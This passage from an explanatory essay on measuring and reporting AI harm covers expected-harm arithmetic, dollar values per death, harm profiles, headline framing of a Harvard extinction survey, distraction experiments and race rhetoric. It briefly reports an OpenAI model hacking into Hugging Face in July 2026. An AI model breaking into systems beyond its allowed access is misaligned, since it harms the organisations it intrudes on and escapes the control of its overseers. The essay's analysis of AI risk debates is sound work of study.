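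Ranking risks by expected harm also means that a very unlikely disaster can outweigh all the others if it is imagined to be large enough. If extinction counts as a harm to the 100 trillion people who might otherwise have been born, then a one-in-a-billion chance of it equals an expected loss of 100,000 lives. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, because a stranger could use the same arithmetic to demand your wallet by threatening something terrible enough. Most people would refuse, but there is no agreed rule for when a probability is small enough to ignore.

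Some people also reject the idea that 10,000 certain deaths are as bad as a 1 percent chance of a million. A country can recover from 10,000 deaths but might not recover from a million, which is a reason to give catastrophes extra weight. Others would give more weight to the 10,000 certain deaths, because those people will die if nobody helps them.

Even an accurate figure for expected harm wouldn't show where to spend money, because some dangers are much easier to reduce than others. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel which measures would work. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about twice as likely as one from AI, but they would still have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. Hadshar suggests this was because they thought work on AI risk was short of money. People can therefore agree about what to do next even when their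 probability estimates differ greatly.

Expected harm is most useful for finding which assumptions a conclusion depends on. If a policy makes sense at both the 0.01 and 0.35 percent estimates, the disagreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't matter for that policy. If it makes sense only at 0.35 percent, its supporters should say that it depends on the higher estimate.

### How many dollars equal a death?

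The harms discussed so far have all been deaths. People also lose money, jobs, privacy and political freedom because of AI, and adding all these harms together requires a common unit. Researchers choose one, sometimes unintentionally, whenever they define a catastrophe by deaths or by financial loss.

The table divides the money by the deaths in three such definitions.

| Definition | Deaths | Financial loss | Dollars per death |
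|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" harm in the Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Catastrophe in California's SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Major harm event in the 2026 forecasts | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

None of the sources proposed these figures as prices for a life. But treating the two halves of a definition as equally bad implies the price in the last column, and the highest price is 20,000 times the lowest.

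The US Department of Transportation currently sets the *value of a statistical life* at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The value is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 for a safer road that cuts their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to save one life on average. At that value, a million deaths would equal a loss of $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the $100 billion loss that the Delphi study puts at the same level. A $100 billion loss would equal about 7,000 deaths.

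Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

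Axios opened its report on the study with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but a cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would also count as a catastrophe in the study. We don't know how much of the panel's 21.5 percent probability for dangerous capabilities is about deaths, so it would be a mistake to multiply that figure by a million deaths.

The official value also involves moral choices. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult rate, and in February 2026 it went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). The Department of Transportation raises its figure as incomes grow. People in poor countries can't pay as much for safety, so a worldwide total based on willingness to pay would give their deaths less weight. Most people would find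 that unacceptable in a measure of AI's harm to humanity.

### Harms without a price, and harms counted twice

Money is an even worse measure of political harm. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. An economist could estimate the lost output, but people who live under a dictatorship lose more than income. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression, and sensibly don't answer. Their scale describes such harms in words. It leaves out harm to animals and to AI systems, so a total based on it would value both at zero.

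Adding up risks can also count the same disaster twice. Some of the Delphi study's categories overlap, such as "weapons and cyberattacks", with a 21.0 percent chance of catastrophe, and "dangerous capabilities", with 21.5 percent. The chance of a catastrophe from either is about 21.5 percent if the two categories cover exactly the same disasters, and 42.5 percent if they never overlap and never happen together. Nobody can choose between these numbers without knowing which disasters each expert had in mind. The "competitive dynamics" category makes the problem worse, because a race between companies mostly does damage by making other disasters on the list more likely.

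Financial harms overlap too. When a company replaces a worker with software, she loses her wages and the company saves them. An analyst who counts her lost wages as a harm should not count the same sum again as lost consumer spending, unless the analyst can show that the company's owners spend less of it than she would have.

A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes 1,000 investors $1 million richer each and costs 10,000 workers $50,000 each. The country is $500 million better off, but ten people lost money for every one who gained. The Delphi panel rated AI's users and the people affected by its decisions as the most vulnerable to its risks, and the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Some economists give more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person, but they have to decide how much more.

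### Should benefits be subtracted?

In the summer of 2026, the same panel forecast AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, a difference of 1.15 million lives a year. Rapid progress also raises the experts' estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 from 1 to 5 percent. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the extra four percentage points amount to 32 million expected deaths, and the health benefit would have to last 28 years to offset them. If rapid progress added only half a percentage point, three and a half years would be enough.

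This comparison is very rough because it combines medians from separate questions and leaves out every other benefit, including the ten extra years of American life expectancy that the experts forecast for 2100. But it shows that whether the net result is positive or negative can depend on a probability that nobody knows how to check.

The choice of measure matters for benefits as much as for harms, because AI looks very valuable in dollars but seems to make almost no difference to life satisfaction. The panel expected American chatbot users to want about $450, on average, to give up AI for a month in 2026, though a few heavy users account for much of that. It also expected worldwide life satisfaction, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, even with rapid progress.

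Benefits should be subtracted from a harm only when people can't have them without it. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis has to accept or reject them as a whole, so it should count both the injuries they prevent and the ones they cause. But Waymo could fix its cars' behaviour at construction sites without giving up their good record elsewhere, so that record doesn't justify leaving the fault unfixed.

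### A profile instead of a total

Any single total for AI's harm therefore depends on how one values a life or democracy, how much weight one gives to harms to the poor, and how one treats tiny probabilities. Two careful analysts could get totals that differ a thousandfold from the same evidence. It is more honest to publish a *profile of harms*, which lists deaths, injuries, lost income, violations of rights and other harms separately, each in its own unit.

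Each line of a profile should also give the period, who bears the harm, and whether the figure is a count, an estimate or a forecast. Benefits should go in a separate column, so that readers can choose whether to subtract them. When groups of forecasters disagree, the line should give the range, such as 0.38 to 3 percent for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, rather than an average that no group believes. If two lines may include the same disaster, a note should warn readers not to add them.

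A profile is sometimes enough to make a decision. If one policy does less harm than another on every line and has at least the same benefits, policymakers can choose it without putting a dollar value on a life. More often, one policy would save jobs and another would reduce a small chance of mass death. A profile shows that tradeoff but doesn't settle how many jobs are worth giving up to lower the chance of mass death by a hundredth of a percentage point. Somebody still has to make that judgment, and AI experts have no special authority on it.

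## How framing changes the debate

A headline has room for only one entry from a profile of harms. Its writer chooses that entry, along with a unit, a period and a comparison. *Framing* means presenting the same facts so that some aspects stand out, and different framings can leave readers with opposite impressions even when every number is right.

### Four accurate headlines from one survey

The Harvard event on AI and extinction, whose audience gave such high estimates of the risk, took place on 11 March 2026 and drew about 180 people. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin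 and Soares compare the answers of the 89 people who filled in the same questionnaire before and after the event.

The main question was AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents picked one of seven ranges. In the table, "catastrophe" means extinction or disempowerment.

| Headline | Choice behind it | An equally accurate alternative |
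|---|---|---|
| Talk raises estimated risk of AI catastrophe by 40 percent | Relative change in the median, from 50 to 70 percent | Talk raises average estimate by 6 points |
| Unchecked AI will probably end in catastrophe, audience says | No time horizon | Unchecked AI will probably end in catastrophe sooner or later, audience says |
| Audience thinks AI catastrophe 14 times as likely as researchers do | Comparison of medians, 70 and 5 percent | Audience thinks it 3.5 times as likely (means of 56.9 and 16.2 percent) |
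| Leave AI companies alone and catastrophe is likely, audience says | Companies as the agent to blame | Leave AI unchecked and catastrophe is likely, audience says |

The median answer rose 40 percent, from 50 to 70, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The values 50 and 70 are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the median could only stay the same or move by a whole range.

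The question gave no time frame, so someone thinking of 2030 and someone thinking of 2400 could give the same answer. Most readers of the headline will probably think of their own lifetimes. The comparison with researchers is also unreliable, because they answered the unaltered question in 2023.

Blaming companies rather than AI also changes who seems able to fix the problem. Readers who blame the company may turn to lawmakers instead of waiting for better engineering. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the people behind them.

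This audience was unusual, which none of the headlines mentions. Before the event, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

After the event, twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. There was no control group, so we don't know how many would have changed their answers after an unrelated event. But random changes would have lowered about as many estimates as they raised, so something at the event probably did push the estimates higher. It might have been the arguments, or the awkwardness of disagreeing with a speaker they had just heard. Soares also co-wrote the study. Participants answered the questionnaire straight after the talk, so we can't tell whether the effect lasted a week.

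### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement argued that such warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

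One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

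The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The earlier result for capability comes from the first experiment, and the earlier results for likelihood and impact come from the second.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (significant) | +0.25 (significant) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (significant) | +0.12 |
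| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means after a correction for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which just missed significance (an adjusted *P* of 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). It didn't reappear in the third experiment, whose figures imply a 95 percent interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. That is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one of 0.42. The distraction claim therefore looks weak for individual readers, who don't seem to worry less about one danger of AI when they worry more about another.

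Both sides could find support in this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post sympathetic to fears of extinction, took it as proof that the distraction claim is false. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, led with the finding that people worry more about present risks. That fairly summarizes the ratings for capability and likelihood, but participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally.

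The experiments are much less informative about governments and funders. A participant can give every harm a high rating, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to leave some out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the open questions. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords was talking about policymakers when it warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract from more immediate issues.

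Showing distraction at that level would require evidence that talk of extinction shifted money or attention, and that present harms received less as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into roughly these steps and questions each one. For example, technology executives who lobby for self-regulation may well draw attention away from present harms, but they might have had just as much influence if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's SB 53 is difficult for either side to use as evidence. It requires reports of critical safety incidents but not of voice-cloning scams, which suggests distraction unless the alternative was no reporting law at all.

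Fear of extinction also seems to be a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a list of 18, and had them pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked ones may still persuade some people. The test took place in October 2025, almost a year before the alarm of September 2026. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations that take extinction seriously, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build support for regulation. If politicians follow that advice, a rise in talk about present harms could partly result from fear of future ones.

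### Is the news unusually gloomy about AI?

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to label the tone and implied moral of 8,924 articles about AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33 percent of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions.

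North American news is negative about most topics, and slightly less so about AI, so its AI coverage doesn't show that journalists there are especially afraid of AI. Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that mentioned AI but were about something else. Of these, 41 percent were negative in North America, compared with 15 to 24 percent in the other regions.

North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and the gap shrank to 5 points when the researchers held tone constant. That adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since an article about AI fraud is negative because of the fraud. The sample is in English, so it is weak evidence of what most people in China read.

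Coverage also differs in whom it blames. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries by type. Malicious use of AI was prominent in both right-wing (43 percent of articles) and left-wing (36 percent) American outlets. But right-wing outlets warned of governments making AI "woke", while left-wing ones warned of AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories, a difference that counting articles by type of harm would miss.

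Journalists' sources also matter. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found that coverage was mostly cautious but more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

### Present harms first, or catastrophe first?

Gebru, Bender and the editors of *Nature* put present harms first. People can agree with them and still think catastrophe is possible. Present harms have identifiable victims, so a government can try a remedy and check whether it worked. For example, a city that forbids arrests based on facial recognition alone can compare the number of wrongful arrests before and after the ban. Efforts to prevent extinction can't be checked this way, so money could go to useless measures for decades without anyone noticing.

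In response to the *Nature* editorial, *Big bang, low bar* argues from expected harm that a worse outcome deserves attention at a lower probability. This is a good reason to pay some attention to catastrophe, but the probabilities are too uncertain for it to settle how much.

Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky prioritize catastrophe, mainly because it would be irreversible. A court can compensate a man the police wrongly arrested, and a company can fix a biased hiring system, but after extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. If the first failure causes extinction, evidence of harm will come too late to prevent it.

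*VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for analysing public debate about AI, objects that stories of doom lead people to overestimate the chance of very unlikely events and to reject useful technology. Such stories may even inspire violence. Early in 2026, somebody attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Morris adds that headlines about the 2023 statement suggested extinction might be near, although some signatories may have meant only that the risk wasn't zero.

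These are good reasons to warn people carefully, but not to think the warning is false. Anyone who uses the word "overestimate" is assuming that the true probability is low, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had far-reaching effects but are still tools. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI like a separate species.

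*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places opinions on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the *bottlenecks*, such as regulation and habit, that slow its effects. Chief executives who promise a century of progress in a few years take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks. The essay argues that some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing down the technology, do the same. Other people see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, so they resist even self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

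Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. In medicine, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years, so the useful question is how to speed up trials without making them less safe. This view suggests that harm from AI also depends a lot on how institutions adapt. The essay calls for many defences besides making AI models safe, and argues that the most neglected is society's resilience when something goes wrong.

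Bottlenecks don't slow every kind of harm, though. A hospital has to decide to use a diagnostic system before the system can misdiagnose its patients, but Hugging Face hadn't adopted the OpenAI model that hacked into it in July 2026. Morris also thinks this frame makes people complacent, because AI companies now use AI to speed up their own research, which could make progress much faster than it was with earlier technologies.

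Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Harm that needs nobody's permission, such as the hack, makes resilience more important. Relying on resilience is still risky, because institutions may not strengthen their defences as fast as AI learns to get past them. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make that risk look greater than it did in 2025.

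People who see AI as normal technology and people who fear rapid superintelligence disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) recommends independent audits, openness from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field's name was a marketing term. The organisers of a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College coined it in a funding proposal because they needed one label for a varied set of problems. On this view, warnings of all-powerful AI continue that marketing.

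*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists ways that talk of extinction can benefit AI companies: it makes their products seem powerful, attracts investors, gives executives a leading role in writing the rules, and draws attention away from awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. Academics who are sincerely worried can serve the companies' interests without meaning to.

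A claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it, as when a smoke alarm company warns about fire. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also doubts that companies deliberately use talk of extinction as a distraction. OpenAI's agreements restricting what people could say seem to have covered all kinds of harm, and companies have recently expressed plenty of public concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands.

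People who suspect that a warning about AI is a sales pitch can point to the speaker's conduct, as critics of the 2023 signatories did. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* applies this test to Anthropic's chief executive, who expected "powerful AI" within a year or two but proposed starting with transparency laws. Stricter laws would have to wait for evidence from the first ones, and governments are slow. By this standard, Coxon's resignation counts for more than any chief executive's essay, but conduct is evidence only of whether a person believes the warning, not of whether it is correct.

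### Fear as a handicap in a race

Donald Trump has declared that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Pew Research Center, 2026). If AI will determine which countries are rich and well defended, a democracy that slows down alone gives up its say in how others use the technology without making the world safer.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a less warlike version of the argument. According to the piece, Western countries treat AI as a safety issue, which leaves hospitals, banks and other institutions unsure what they may do, and institutions respond to predictability. China created a single National Data Administration in 2023, while Australia divides responsibility for data among several regulators. This is a good argument for clear rules, but those rules can also be strict, since a bank has the predictability it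 needs if it knows exactly which tests a system must pass.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story may misrepresent China's priorities, and that it crowds out useful policy and undermines cooperation. Supporters of the race can answer that a country doesn't need to know its rival's intentions to worry about its capabilities. Joe Biden, too, stressed keeping AI technology from adversaries. Like the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, the complaint about crowding out policy needs evidence about where attention would otherwise have gone.

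Americans seem to want the U.S. to lead in AI, but not if that means looser rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports public attitudes broadly in line with the White House's. But when an April 2026 poll made voters choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

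### Rules for reporting a claim about AI harm

1. Name the harm, and make clear whether it has happened. In early December 2026 the newest of about 19,533 entries in the OECD's monitor was only a warning, that advanced AI might cause a global collapse in asset values.

2. Name the group asked. "Harvard audience" suggests professors, but only 8 of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers. "People who chose to attend a talk about AI and extinction" is longer and much more informative.

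3. Give the denominator. The OECD's total grew by about 1,900 in the eleven weeks after mid-September, which means little without a measure of AI use or press coverage.

4. State the comparison, and compare like with like. A median belongs beside a median, and a region's AI news beside its other news. For a harm rate, the comparison is what would have happened without AI.

5. Report the uncertainty, including any assumption or missing date. "No distraction effect" is less accurate than "no consistent effect, though a small one is possible".

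A reporter who followed these rules at Harvard might have written in the first paragraph: "Of 89 people who chose to attend a talk on AI and extinction, 29 raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The question set no date and assumed that nobody restrains AI companies. There was no control group."
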